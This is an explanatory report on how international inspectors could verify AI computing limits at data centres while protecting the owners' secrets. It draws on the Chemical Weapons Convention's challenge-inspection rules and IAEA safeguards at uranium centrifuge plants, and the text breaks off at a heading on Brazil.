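# Managed access and the protection of secrets in international inspections of AI data centres

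## What inspectors of a data centre need to know and what its owner needs to hide

Managed access is the arms-control term for letting foreign inspectors into a sensitive site under negotiated rules. The inspectors check an agreed fact about the site, and the owner covers, removes or restricts access to anything sensitive that has no bearing on that fact. Since about 2023, a small group of researchers has been asking whether a similar arrangement could work at AI data centres, where companies and governments build and run AI systems on specialised chips. Their interest comes from proposals for an international agreement to limit AI computing. Under such an agreement, a state or company (the host) would formally declare what it has and what it does with it, and a foreign or international party (the inspector) would check the declaration at the site.

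No such agreement exists. The AI dialogue that the United States and China announced in September 2026 has no means of verification or enforcement (War on the Rocks, *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?*, 2026). Neither government has explained how their later understanding on military AI would work, according to Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026).

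### Chips, clusters and operations

An AI chip is built to multiply large tables of numbers very fast. Most of the proposals measure chips against the H100, which the American company Nvidia released in 2022, so a newer chip that is three times as fast counts as three "H100-equivalents". A server is a box that holds several chips, commonly eight, with memory and network ports. Servers sit in tall metal cabinets called racks, which stand in rows in a data hall. A cluster is a group of chips networked closely enough to work on one task.

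That task may be training or inference. A model is a very long list of numbers, called weights, and training adjusts them repeatedly until the model's output fits a large body of examples. Inference means running the finished model, for example to answer a question or write a program. The chips in a training run have to exchange their adjustments constantly, but a small group of chips can handle inference more or less alone, with little more than text going in and out. For this reason, Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, think that giving such groups only very slow outside connections could rule out large training runs while still allowing inference.

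The usual measure of computation is the floating-point operation (FLOP), which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Total FLOP measures the work in a job, and FLOP per second measures the speed of the machine. An H100 chip reaches about 10¹⁵ operations a second at its peak and, say, 40 per cent of that in a real training run. At the lower speed, a thousand H100s would take 29 days to perform 10²⁴ operations, and sixteen would take about five years.

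### What an agreement might limit

Those last two numbers, 10²⁴ and 16, come from the strictest of the detailed proposals, a draft treaty by four researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a Californian non-profit that wants to halt the development of superintelligent AI. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) would ban training runs above 10²⁴ FLOP, require approval and monitoring for runs between 10²² and 10²⁴, and forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100-equivalents (about $500,000 worth in 2025) outside a monitored site. Training DeepSeek-R1, which a Chinese company released in January 2025, took roughly 4 × 10²⁴ FLOP by the draft's own figures, which is already above the proposed limit.

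Other drafts are looser. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares four proposals, which cap a training run at between 10²⁴ and 10²⁷ FLOP. Two of them also cap speed, at 10¹⁹ or 10²⁰ FLOP per second. This in effect limits the number of chips, since those are the peak speeds of about 10,000 and 100,000 H100s.

An agreement could also restrict certain kinds of work. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) lists possible rules, including a duty to test the largest models for dangerous abilities and a limit on large models built for military use.

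A signatory would want proof that its rival is complying, because if it holds back and the rival does not, it has weakened itself and may face the same danger anyway. Scher and colleagues expect the US and Chinese governments each to assume that the other is hiding chips. An honest host also wants proof, because otherwise nobody has grounds to believe its declaration.

### How large, and doing what?

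Under these proposals, inspectors mainly need to know how large a site's cluster is and whether it is running training, inference, or something unrelated to AI, such as a weather simulation.

Inspectors can sometimes rule out a large training run from the size of a site alone. The number of chips multiplied by their speed and the time available gives an upper limit on the computation a site can have done. A hall with 16 H100s, working alone, cannot have finished a training run of 10²⁴ operations in the last year. A cluster of 10,000 could do it in three days, so at a site that size the chip count can't show whether such a run took place, and the inspector has to find out what the chips were doing.

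Inspectors can count chips by eye, and *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (2024) lists chip identifiers and total computing power among the things to check on a visit. It is harder to tell what work the chips are doing, because a rack that trains a weapons model looks and sounds much like one that answers homework questions. According to the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a person standing in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations without special tools. Researchers have proposed many such tools, though *US-China Verification of Frontier AI* (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026) notes that they "vary in maturity". A tool good enough to identify the work may also pick up the information the host most wants to keep secret.

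### The secrets

The most valuable thing in a cluster's memory is usually a set of model weights. Anyone who copies them gets the model without paying to train it. A trillion weights at two bytes each take up two terabytes, which fits on a pocket-sized drive. Rival companies would want them, and so would foreign governments, as Shah and Feldman (2026) warn in *The Global Data Center Boom Is a Gift to Spies*.

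Algorithms and architecture (the training methods, and the way a model's layers of calculation fit together) are worth stealing because they can reduce the computation needed to train a model. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that better methods cut the operations needed for a given level of ability to a third every year. On that estimate, if a competitor one year behind saw the leader's code, it could do with its present chips what would otherwise take three times as many. Such a leak would hurt the agreement as well as the host, because the thief could build a more capable model without crossing the FLOP limit.

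A competitor can learn from training data what the developer bought, collected or wrote, and the data may also contain personal records. Custom
 data consists of what people type into a model and what it returns, which a foreign intelligence service could use against people and firms who had no say in the agreement. Some customers may be military. The US military runs an unclassified version of Anthropic's model Claude on Amazon's commercial cloud, according to the news item *Iran struck AWS facilities in Bahrain and the UAE, threatened data centers*. Where the work is classified, even knowing which racks do it and when they are busy would help a rival state.

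This information is at risk mainly when the inspector asks what type of work the chips are doing. Counting the chips exposes less, but it still requires letting an outsider walk through the building, where there are other things the owner needs to hide.

The network layout is one of the things a data centre's owner needs to hide. In January 2026 a jury convicted Linwei Ding, a former Google engineer, of economic espionage and theft of trade secrets. The US Department of Justice says that the secrets concerned the hardware and software that Google's data centres use to train and serve large models, and that Ding told potential investors he could build an AI supercomputer by copying and modifying Google's technology. Ding took more than 2,000 pages, which TechSpot reports covered the low-level software that the chips use to communicate. An inspector who followed the cables in a hall would learn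 far less than Ding took, but perhaps enough to interest a competitor's engineers.

The owner also needs to hide the site's physical weak points. Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates in March 2026 and damaged a third in Bahrain; Fortune (2026) reported structural damage and disrupted power. Kahn (2026) observed that data centres have addresses that drones can hit. The address of a large site is rarely much of a secret, but an inspector may well learn details that are, such as which transformer feeds which hall and what happens to the cooling if one pump house burns. Those details would be useful to a military planner.

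Whether the chip count is secret depends on the host. Koopmanschap and Barten, working from data by the research group Epoch AI, report that outsiders can trace 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to a named company. But Epoch's catalogue of large sites gives the location of only 15 per cent of the 20.2 million. Outsiders therefore often know roughly how many chips a company owns but seldom how many are in a given hall. A state that wants its rivals to overestimate how many chips it has would keep the count secret, as would a host that had obtained its chips in breach of export controls. Baker and colleagues still think that which chips a host owns is much less sensitive than how it uses them, because a count is of little direct help to a competitor. They acknowledge that a list of clusters could be used to choose targets for attack, but reply that the United States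 and the Soviet Union told each other where their nuclear weapon bases were.

Visitors can also leave hardware behind. Shah and Feldman describe how a tenant or repair technician with regular access to a shared data centre could plant a listening device or swap a component for a doctored one. An inspector under escort would have fewer chances, but a sensible host would still take the possibility into account.

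### A curtain and a coloured light

Suppose a hall has ten racks of 32 H100s each, and the host has declared 320 chips, all used for inference. Nine racks serve the public and the tenth serves the defence ministry.

Under managed access, the host covers the tenth rack and opens the rest. The inspector counts 288 chips and either takes the other 32 on trust or negotiates a partial view, such as the outline of the servers with their labels taped over. A host that meant to cheat would use the covered rack, but its 32 chips limit what it could do. At the pace assumed earlier, 32 H100s would need about two and a half years to reach 10²⁴ operations, so the host could not complete a forbidden run of that size between annual visits. It could, however, exceed the 10²² monitoring threshold in nine days, and a denser rack of newer chips would shorten both times. The parties might also agree to open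 only a few racks, chosen at random. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) suggests limiting inspections to randomly chosen chips or racks, to check whether anyone has tampered with remote monitoring equipment.

An information barrier is a combination of hardware, software and procedures that takes a sensitive measurement and releases only an agreed result, such as yes or no. In the imaginary hall, it could be a sealed meter on the tenth rack's power cable. The meter records how the current rises and falls, compares this with a pattern that both sides have agreed represents inference, shows a green or red light, and erases the recording. The inspector never sees the recording, which might reveal more about the ministry's work than the host would accept. The meter lets the inspector check the tenth rack, which the curtain alone would exclude from the inspection,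 but reveals only whether the current matches the agreed pattern.

The drawback is that both sides have to trust a box. The inspector needs to know that the host has not rigged it to show a green light whatever the result, and the host needs to know that it contains no hidden memory or transmitter. Harack (2026), in *AI Verification*, thinks software has an advantage over people here, because a human inspector remembers what he saw, while both parties can read a program line by line to check that it keeps nothing. Baker and colleagues describe a larger version for AI, a computing cluster whose security both parties have confirmed. The host can feed weights, data and code into the cluster, which outputs little more than a verdict.

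Each verdict still reveals some information, and an inspector free to put a thousand different questions to the box could learn a good deal from the answers. Fixing the questions in advance and letting the host read them could limit this. Harack points out, however, that a host who knows the test can prepare for it, and that some tests, such as those for knowledge of biological weapons, contain dangerous material themselves. The two sides would have to bargain over how much the host may know about the inspector's questions.

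### Three errors

An inspection can miss a violation, accuse an honest host, or leak a secret, and reducing one of these errors tends to make another worse. As a hypothetical example, suppose inspectors fit the sealed meter at 200 sites, two of which are cheating. If the meter shows red at 90 per cent of cheating sites and, by mistake, at 5 per cent of honest ones, about twelve sites will show red on average, and ten of those will belong to honest hosts.

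The inspectors could retune the meter to flag fewer honest hosts, but they would then miss more cheats. They could instead leave the meter as it is and look more closely at the twelve hosts it flagged. Baker and colleagues suggest something similar for ambiguous findings, starting with a request for clarification, then an investigation, then a demand for more intrusive checks or a temporary pause of the cluster. But each step exposes more of the site, and most of the flagged sites have done nothing wrong. An inspecting state that cared more about the secrets than the agreement might welcome false alarms, because they would justify more access.

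The right balance between inspection and secrecy depends on what one thinks is at stake. Scher and colleagues admit that verification under their draft could leak sensitive information, but accept the risk because they believe the alternative is a race that could end in human extinction. A government that rates that danger lower will worry more about leaks. It has some reason to, because inspectors can withdraw a false accusation and may catch a missed violation on the next visit, but nobody can recall a copied set of weights. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* recounts that American drug makers in the 1990s also feared losing trade secrets to inspectors, and so lobbied against a verification protocol for the treaty that bans biological weapons.

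## Managed access under the Chemical Weapons Convention

American chemical companies also risked losing trade secrets to foreign inspectors, but many of the large ones supported the treaty. At the hearing recorded in the Senate Foreign Relations Committee's *Chemical Weapons Convention* (1997), Senator Joe Biden said that the industry had helped write the rules for inspections, including the protections for business secrets. But the committee's chairman, Jesse Helms, feared that foreign competitors would use the treaty for industrial espionage. He pictured officials from Iran and China knocking on the doors of small American firms and demanding to go through their records.

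The treaty, in force since April 1997, bans the development, production, stockpiling and use of chemical weapons. The Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW), based in The Hague, carries out the inspections. In the OPCW's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, the full treaty text, Article IX covers the political side of a challenge inspection, Part X of the Verification Annex sets the timetable and the rules of access, and the Confidentiality Annex covers the information inspectors take away.

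The OPCW also makes routine visits to sites that governments have declared. An ordinary chemical plant gets at least 120 hours' notice, and the inspectors stay for no more than 24 hours unless both sides agree to an extension. A challenge inspection starts when one state suspects another of breaking the treaty and names the place it wants the OPCW to inspect.

### Notice, votes and perimeters

Any member state may request a challenge inspection of any place under another member's control, declared or not. Members should, where possible, try to settle their doubts by correspondence first (a state asked for clarification has ten days to answer), but they may skip this step. The accuser sends its request simultaneously to the OPCW's Director-General and to the Executive Council, a committee of member states. In the request, it must name the state and the point of entry, describe the size and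 type of the site, and explain which rule it thinks the host has broken and what information it is relying on. The accuser can give the exact location later, provided the Director-General receives it in time to give the host 12 hours' notice.

An inspection does not need the Executive Council's approval, but the Council can stop it within 12 hours of receiving the request. It can do so only if three quarters of all its members find the request frivolous, abusive or clearly outside the treaty. Neither the state requesting the inspection nor the state to be inspected takes part in the decision. Because the threshold is a share of all members, not only those who vote, abstaining or missing the meeting has the same effect as voting to let the inspection proceed.

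The Director-General then picks a team that includes no nationals of either state. The accusing state may send an observer. The host should normally accept the observer, and the final report records any refusal. The observer can talk to their embassy throughout the inspection and make recommendations to the team, but can go only where the host allows inside the site.

The accuser also draws the first boundary, which the treaty calls the requested perimeter. It must run at least 10 metres outside any building and may not cut through an existing security fence. A host that objects must propose an alternative perimeter that contains the whole requested one, so it can move the line outwards but can't exclude a building. If the two sides can't agree on a final perimeter, the host's version is used. Either way, the host must give the inspectors access within the requested perimeter. By objecting,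 it gains mostly time, and some distance between its buildings and the inspectors' instruments.

If the host of an undeclared site receives the minimum notice at noon on a Monday and uses all the time it is allowed, it can delay the inspectors' entry until noon on Saturday, five days later. The inspectors land at midnight that night. The host has until midnight on Tuesday to propose its own perimeter and until noon on Wednesday to bring the team there. The two sides may then argue about the perimeter for another 72 hours, but the host must let the team in by the end of that period, 108 hours after the landing. At most declared sites the host would have far less time, because it must bring the inspectors to the perimeter within 24 hours of their landing and may then spend no more than three hours on briefing and discussion.

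A host could move a good deal out of a building in five days, so the treaty also provides for a record of what leaves. No later than 12 hours after the inspectors land, the host must start logging, photographing or filming every vehicle that leaves the requested perimeter. The inspectors take over this work when they reach the site. They may inspect departing vehicles under managed access, and they may take wipes and samples of air, soil and waste water in a band up to 50 metres wide outside the perimeter.

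These precautions have gaps. In the example, nobody has to record anything before noon on Tuesday, a full day after the notice, and the host may do the recording itself until the inspectors arrive on Wednesday. The inspectors may never search people or private cars leaving the site. A government could hardly remove a reactor vessel this way, but it could remove papers, a small stock of chemicals or, from a data centre, a drive containing a model's weights.

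### What the host may cover

Before the inspectors enter, the site's operators brief them on its layout and give them a scale map. The host may point out equipment, documents or areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. The team writes an inspection plan, then negotiates with the host over how far the inspectors may go in each place, what they may do there, and what the host will do or provide itself. The inspectors should begin with the least intrusive procedure they think will work. The inspection can last up to 84 hours, unless the host agrees to extend it.

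The host has a general duty to allow "the greatest degree of access", subject to its constitutional rules on property and searches. It may also take whatever measures it needs to protect national security, but not to conceal a violation. Part X gives seven examples of measures a host may take, and the host may propose others.

The host may remove sensitive papers from the offices. This protects customer lists and process manuals, but the host could also remove the production log that the inspectors need to answer their question. The inspectors can ask to see particular records, and the host can negotiate over these requests too.

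The inspected state may shroud sensitive displays, stores and equipment. A separate entry in the Convention's list covers individual pieces of equipment, such as computers and electronic systems. A shroud hides details but usually not size or position, so an inspector can still see that a large vessel stands between two smaller ones and ask what it is for.

The host may log off its computers and turn off devices that show data. In a chemical plant, a reaction's temperature and pressure can be more valuable to a competitor than the sight of the reaction vessel. Turning off the displays protects those figures and barely hinders the inspection, unless the dispute is about what the plant is making at that moment.

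The limit on sample analysis has been the most controversial measure. Identifying every compound in a sample would reveal much of a company's process, so the host may restrict the analysis to whether the sample contains chemicals on the treaty's three lists, called schedules, or their breakdown products. The schedules range from chemical weapons and their direct ingredients to common industrial chemicals that could be used to make those ingredients. Inspectors get a yes or no for each listed chemical, much as they would from an information barrier, and learn nothing about the rest of the sample.

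However, a weapon may contain a chemical that is not on the lists. The Senate Intelligence Committee raised this problem when it reviewed the treaty in 1994. Russian dissident scientists had alleged that their country had a programme to develop new chemical weapons from unlisted substances. The US government wanted inspectors to carry equipment that could identify such substances, and told the committee that this was especially important for challenge inspections. The committee pointed out that a host could use the treaty's limit to restrict what the equipment looked for, however good the equipment was. The treaty's members can add chemicals to the lists, and they changed Schedule 1 with effect from June 2020, but a new entry helps only after someone outside the state violating the treaty knows that the chemical exists.

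Under random selective access, the host sets the number or percentage of buildings that inspectors may enter, and the inspectors choose which ones. If a site has 20 buildings and the inspectors may enter five, they have a 25 per cent chance of finding a violation confined to one building, and about 60 per cent if it occupies three. The other 15 buildings stay closed, but the host cannot know beforehand which ones they will be. The same method can apply to rooms within a sensitive building. How well it works depends on how many buildings or rooms the inspectors may enter, which the parties have to negotiate, and on the host being unable to move the evidence once the inspectors have chosen.

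In exceptional cases, the host may admit only individual inspectors to certain parts of the site, so fewer people see the secret. But the rest of the team then has to rely on one colleague's memory and judgement, and the host can dispute one inspector's account more easily than an account given by six.

### The duty to offer something else

A host that used all of these measures at once could leave inspectors with little to see but sheets and blank screens. To prevent this, Part X requires a host that gives less than full access to a place, an activity or a piece of information to make every reasonable effort to settle the inspectors' concern in another way. The host must also try to show that anything it has covered or closed off has nothing to do with the suspected violation. The treaty's examples of how to do this include lifting part of a shroud and letting the inspectors look into a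 closed room from the doorway.

For example, inspectors might suspect a plant of making nerve agent, where the host has covered a row of vessels that it says it uses to make a secret fuel additive. The host could lift the cover enough to show the pipes at the bottom. If that did not satisfy the inspectors, the host could let them wipe the outside of a valve and test the wipe only for listed chemicals. If the test found none, the inspectors would have more reason to believe that the vessels had not held nerve agent, without learning the recipe for the additive.

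But the host only has to make a "reasonable" effort, and what counts as reasonable is open to argument. Although the inspectors cannot force their way in, their final report, which goes to every member state, must assess the degree and nature of the access and cooperation they received, as well as the facts they found. The Executive Council then considers whether the host has broken the treaty and whether the accuser abused its right to request an inspection. If the accuser did, it may have to bear some of the cost. If the host is at fault and does not put matters right, the conference of all the members can suspend its rights under the treaty, and in grave cases must take the matter to the UN General Assembly and Security Council. A host with something to hide might sensibly prefer a poor report on its cooperation, which would give its opponents a strong suspicion but no proof, to a proven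 violation.

### What the inspectors may take home

The protection of secrets starts with limits on what inspectors may collect and keep. They may ask only for information they need for their task, and may not record unrelated things they happen to see. They may not keep material they later find irrelevant. Photographs and plans needed only for inspecting one site can be kept locked up at that site.

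The host also sees the report before most other states do. The inspectors must give the Director-General a preliminary version within 72 hours of returning, and it goes to the accuser, the host and the Executive Council. Within 20 days of the end of the inspection, the host receives a draft of the final report and may mark anything unrelated to chemical weapons that it does not want shared outside the OPCW's own staff, the Technical Secretariat. The Secretariat decides which of the host's changes to make, and adopts them where it can. The final report is due within 30 days. It describes the inspectors' work in general terms, and the details of the suspected violation go into an appendix that the Secretariat keeps.

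The OPCW treats information as confidential if the state it concerns has marked it so, or if the Director-General thinks its release could harm that state or the treaty. Staff grade the information by sensitivity and, as far as possible, store it in a form that does not directly identify the site. Only those who need it for their work may see it. The state that supplied the information makes the final decision on its grade, according to OPCW (2008), a handbook supplement for national officials. OPCW (2017), a decision of the member states, contains the current grading system and guidelines for releasing classified information and dealing with breaches.

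An inspector may not pass on what he has learned, even after he leaves the job. He also signs a secrecy agreement that covers his employment and the following five years. If a member state alleges a leak, the Director-General must investigate promptly, and he can punish staff and, in serious cases, lift their immunity from prosecution. The OPCW accepts no liability for a leak by its staff. A company whose formula was leaked would have to pursue the individual, or persuade its government to take the case to a special commission on confidentiality disputes.

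These rules depend a good deal on inspectors' discretion. In *How Should We "Inspect" Artificial Intelligence?*, a study of old treaties for lessons about AI, Andersson Sundén, Leklem and Maheshwari (2026) blame a loss of expertise at the OPCW on its seven-year limit on inspectors' service. The limit may also weaken secrecy, since inspectors eventually need another employer, which could be a chemical company.

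### The American exceptions

The United States did not think the treaty's protections were sufficient. When the U.S. Senate (1997) approved ratification, it attached many conditions, including one that required the President to certify that no sample collected in the United States would go to a laboratory abroad. The U.S. House of Representatives' *House Document 105-77* records his certification. The rule is now law, in the U.S. Code's *Title 22—Foreign Relations and Intercourse*.

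In a US test in the 1990s, analysts reportedly worked out secret formulas from samples they took near a rocket-propellant plant. The account is second-hand and is weak evidence by itself. The risk is plausible, though, because traces of a product can collect in the soil and water around a factory, where an inspector may take samples without entering a building.

Keeping the sample in the country deals with part of this danger, because a foreign laboratory cannot run extra tests on a sample it never receives. But a state that suspects the United States of a violation then has to accept an analysis done on American territory. How much this matters depends on who runs the laboratory and who may watch. An OPCW team that did the analysis with its own instruments would give up little by working there, but a team that had to hand the sample to an American laboratory would have to trust the host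 on the point in dispute.

The treaty lets a host restrict what inspectors see but requires it to let the inspection take place. Congress went further. The U.S. Code's *National security exception* (2019) allows the President to deny a request to inspect any facility in the United States if he determines that the inspection may threaten national security. The Congressional Research Service's *Chemical Weapons Convention*, a briefing for members of Congress, reports that supporters of the treaty thought blocking an inspection would violate one of its basic premises. They also thought that the ban on sending samples abroad undermined confidence in verification, and that other countries might use both provisions as an excuse to do the same. Their objection to the refusal clause seems harder to answer, because the rest of the system relies on the host offering some other way to settle the concern,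 and a host that refuses entry altogether offers none.

Other American rules are milder. An FBI agent must accompany each inspection team, except at plants that destroy chemical weapons. Employees of the Environmental Protection Agency and the Occupational Safety and Health Administration may not join, presumably so that companies need not fear fines for violations these officials happen to notice. Inspectors may not look at financial, pricing, personnel, research or patent data unless the treaty requires it. If the owner does not consent to an inspection, the government needs a warrant. According to the U.S. Code, a judge must issue it promptly once the government has shown that the request meets the legal requirements.

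The Senate also gave Congress some leverage against leaks. If an OPCW employee deliberately reveals an American company's secrets and the company loses money, the President must inform Congress within 30 days of learning of it. If the Director-General has not lifted the employee's immunity within a further 270 days, the United States withholds half of its annual contribution until he lifts it or the company has received satisfaction.

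### Trials and early experience

During the negotiations, governments held trial inspections on their own territory, and analysts drew on these to suggest ways to prevent leaks. Trials between rivals would have been a better test, since a government inspecting its own factory has no reason to cheat or spy. The United States and the Soviet Union planned such trials under two agreements. A memorandum signed in Wyoming in 1989 provided for inspections and an exchange of data, and a 1990 agreement called for trial challenge inspections at undeclared sites.

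By the autumn of 1994 the programme was in trouble. The Senate Intelligence Committee reported that Russia had not yet carried out its trial challenge inspection in the United States, and that none of the four other inspections due under the Wyoming memorandum had taken place in either country. One obstacle was the inspectors' equipment, and the committee doubted that Russia would accept more capable instruments in a bilateral trial than other countries accepted under the treaty. Even before any vessel had been covered, the two governments could not agree on what a measuring device should be able to reveal.

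The evidence from real inspections is more encouraging, but it comes from routine visits. In 2000 the GAO, the auditing office of the US Congress, looked at the first seven American companies that the OPCW had inspected. The companies had generally been able to protect their proprietary information. The GAO attributed this partly to the treaty and partly to US law. None of the companies had suffered bad publicity. They reported costs between $6,000 and $107,000, though some of this spread came from inconsistencies in the figures.

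The good result may be partly due to how inspectors normally check such a plant. In *Testimony of The Honorable R. Roger Majak*, a US official described how they follow a declared chemical from delivery through production to storage and shipment, checking whether the quantities add up. They need to know rather little about how the company uses it. They also had the right to ask for samples, but Majak said that none had yet done so. The seven companies' experience is therefore reassuring about inspectors who check shipping records at a declared plant. But it has little bearing on Helms's worry about involuntary inspections, in which a foreign team arrives at short notice, suspects the owner of a crime and wants to take samples from the equipment.

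### A right that nobody seems to have used

As far as is publicly known, no state has requested a challenge inspection in the 29 years since the treaty took effect. Andersson Sundén and colleagues wrote more narrowly in June 2026 that states have historically not invoked challenge inspections when the violator had a great power as its patron.

Their explanation is a little puzzling, because a patron would need the votes of three quarters of the Executive Council to stop an inspection. It must therefore use its influence in other ways. It could punish the accuser through trade or diplomacy, or protect the guilty state afterwards, when the members decide how to respond to the report. A small country might well conclude that it would suffer for making the accusation and achieve nothing. Andersson Sundén and colleagues do not name any cases, so it is hard to judge how often this has happened.

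Another explanation is that a request could expose intelligence sources. An accuser has to state the information behind its suspicion, and the best information may come from an agent or an intercepted call. The US Senate made sharing such information harder by requiring that American intelligence agencies approve anything the government passes to the OPCW, even after it has removed all trace of the source, unless the requirement is waived. The Senate also obliged the President to seek a challenge inspection urgently if he has persuasive evidence of a violation that threatens US security. But if doing so would endanger intelligence sources, he may instead report this to two committee chairmen.

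The accuser may also fear that the inspectors will find nothing. A guilty host can have five days to clean up and can then restrict laboratory analysis to listed chemicals, and a report without evidence of a violation would seem to clear it. The accuser would have used its strongest option and perhaps exposed a source, and the Executive Council might then consider whether the accuser had abused its rights. The accuser could also face a request for an inspection in return. In the treaty's early years, Cuba accused the United States of violations at its Guantanamo Bay base, and the matter stayed unresolved without an inspection. A government that has given itself the power to refuse inspectors may not want to invite a dispute about whether it would use that power.

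The lack of inspection requests can also be read more favourably. States can ask each other for clarification or arrange a visit by mutual consent, which may have resolved some suspicions. The possibility of an inspection may also have deterred violations. But the lack of requests fits deterrence and paralysis equally well, and telling them apart would require knowing which violations governments considered committing and then abandoned. Some officials and analysts worried early on that the right to request an inspection would lose its deterrent effect if no state ever used it.

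For a treaty on AI, Andersson Sundén and colleagues propose that unusual patterns in computing activity trigger an inspection automatically, so that no state has to accuse another. This would spare a small state the risk of confronting a large one. However, the host could still bargain over the perimeter when the inspectors arrived, and an automatic trigger would sometimes send them to an innocent site.

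## Inspections at sensitive nuclear and military sites: centrifuge halls, Iraq and Parchin

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), which checks that states do not divert civilian nuclear material to weapons, routinely makes surprise visits to uranium enrichment plants. No state has to accuse another for a visit to take place. Under an arrangement agreed in 1983, IAEA inspectors can enter the most sensitive part of a plant at two hours' notice, but they do not see inside the centrifuges.

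### The secrets of a centrifuge hall

Natural uranium contains about 0.7 per cent uranium-235, the form that sustains a chain reaction. Most power reactors need 3 to 5 per cent, and bombs usually need about 90. An enrichment plant raises the share by spinning a uranium gas in tall, fast cylinders called centrifuges. Each one separates the gas only slightly, so operators connect hundreds or thousands with pipes into groups called cascades. A plant that makes reactor fuel can make bomb material if the operator connects the cascades differently or feeds them gas that is already enriched. Most of the work needed to make bomb material is done at low enrichment levels. In an example from *Safeguards at Gas Centrifuge Enrichment Plants* (Boyer, 2014), reaching 3.5 per cent takes 63 per cent of the work needed to reach 90 per cent.

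Inspectors in a centrifuge hall have much the same problem as they would in a data hall. The host's main secret is the design of the centrifuge, especially its rotor and bearings, which would interest competitors and any government seeking nuclear weapons.

For years the two sides could not agree on access. In PNNL's *The Path towards Strengthened Safeguards*, a former IAEA official recalls that the plant at Almelo in the Netherlands refused to let inspectors in. He says they could not give assurance from outside that the plant was not enriching uranium to a higher level. According to Walker's *The Hexapartite Safeguards Project* (2017), such disputes delayed a standard approach for more than a decade.

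The Hexapartite Safeguards Project began in November 1980 and brought together six countries with centrifuge technology: the United States, Japan, Australia, Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) and Euratom, the European Community's nuclear inspectorate, also took part. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands quarrelled even though they jointly owned the enrichment company Urenco. Walker found in government archives that by late 1981 the British and Germans feared the Dutch would make their own deal for the Almelo plant. The project nevertheless reached agreement in early 1983. Its conclusions were to apply equally to all the technology holders, according to *Gamma techniques for IAEA safeguards*. This probably made them easier to accept, since no company had to open its centrifuge halls to inspectors unless its rivals did too.

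### Two hours' notice

The project called its solution limited-frequency unannounced access. Inspectors may ask to enter the cascade hall during a scheduled visit or by turning up unannounced, and the operator must let them in within two hours. For all but the largest plants, *Use of Mailbox Approach, Video Surveillance, and Short-Notice Random Inspections* (Boyer, Gordon and Jo, 2006) gives an expected 4 to 12 visits a year to the halls and 12 to 15 to the areas outside, where inspectors check the cylinders of gas that enter and leave the plant.

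Inside the hall, the inspectors follow a route agreed for that plant. They look for unreported equipment that could feed gas in or draw it off, and for pipes that connect cascades in a new order. They compare what they see with albums of reference photographs, which would be valuable to a spy. The albums normally stay at the plant, in an enclosure that both the IAEA and the national authorities have sealed (Durst, McGinnis and colleagues, 2009, *Safeguards Guidance Document for Designers of Commercial Nuclear Facilities*).

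Inspectors can also measure the gas's enrichment from outside a pipe, by detecting the gamma rays that uranium-235 gives off. The project's participants wanted this test to show only whether the enrichment was below 20 per cent, the threshold for highly enriched uranium.

The inspectors do not see the rotors and bearings, which sit inside closed casings. Durst and colleagues state that the IAEA does not need to verify these parts. Operators and governments generally do not allow video cameras in the hall. The IAEA's criteria provide for taking gas samples there, but hosts seldom permit it, so inspectors sample elsewhere or wipe surfaces to check for traces of uranium.

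This narrow view is enough because an operator who wanted to make bomb material in the hall would normally have to change the pipes, and could hardly change them back in two hours. If he rearranged the cascades for 30 days and inspectors made 12 visits a year at random times, the chance of at least one visit during those days would be about 64 per cent. With four visits a year, it would be 29 per cent. An operator who knew the dates in advance could avoid every visit.

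A 64 per cent chance still falls short of the IAEA's goal, which is to detect the production of 25 kilograms of uranium-235 in highly enriched form within a month and with "high confidence". Wipe samples, which the IAEA adopted in the 1990s, improve the chance of detection because traces of highly enriched uranium can remain after the operator has restored the pipes. At four a year, though, surprise visits probably do more to deter cheating than to detect it.

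### Gas that nobody declared

Another weakness of the arrangement was that an operator could, without changing the pipes, run undeclared gas through the plant to make extra reactor-grade uranium and enrich it further at a secret site. The hall would look normal. Boyer and colleagues note that the project did not address this possibility.

In their example, a plant that has understated its capacity by a fifth could use the hidden capacity to produce 75 kilograms of uranium-235 in low-enriched form, the amount the IAEA treats as significant, in 19 days. Inspectors would need 13 random visits a year for an even chance of arriving while the undeclared cylinders were connected. The proposal therefore includes an electronic "mailbox", a tamper-resistant computer in which the operator records each cylinder's number, weight and position when connecting or removing it. The operator has to make these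 entries before knowing whether an inspection is coming. Inspectors open the mailbox when they arrive and compare the entries with what they find.

Inspectors of Georges Besse II, a French centrifuge plant, receive readings from the scales under the cylinders that feed and collect the gas, as Vial, Ganzorig and colleagues describe in *The New Verification Approach Based on Continuous Collection and Analysis* (2021). Software checks whether the uranium that goes in matches what comes out, so an undeclared cylinder should show up as an imbalance. The readings arrive only every ten minutes because the parties did not want to reveal commercial information or details of the centrifuge technology. The operator also worried about malicious code travelling back into the plant, and the system includes a data diode, which lets data flow in one direction only.

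The IAEA began using the system in November 2020 and has reduced its inspection effort at the plant by 60 per cent. It still makes unannounced visits, partly to check that the data are genuine, because the readings pass through the operator's equipment.

The arrangement appears to have worked. Urenco staff reported in *Developments in Safeguards as Applicable to Urenco's Enrichment Plants* (Baker, Dekker and colleagues, 1994) that about nine years of these procedures had enabled inspectors to confirm that the company's plants made only low-enriched uranium. They had an interest in saying so, but they would also have had reason to complain if inspectors were giving away their designs. The best-known thefts of centrifuge designs involved people from the industry. A. Q. Khan, who later led Pakistan's enrichment programme, took Urenco designs in the 1970s while working for a Dutch contractor.

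Short notice can thus make up for a limited view when a violation is visible from outside the machines and slow to undo. Extra racks or new network cables in a data centre would meet both conditions. A switch from inference to training might not, because a cluster already wired for both may need only different software, which the host could stop well within two hours.

### Brazil's screens

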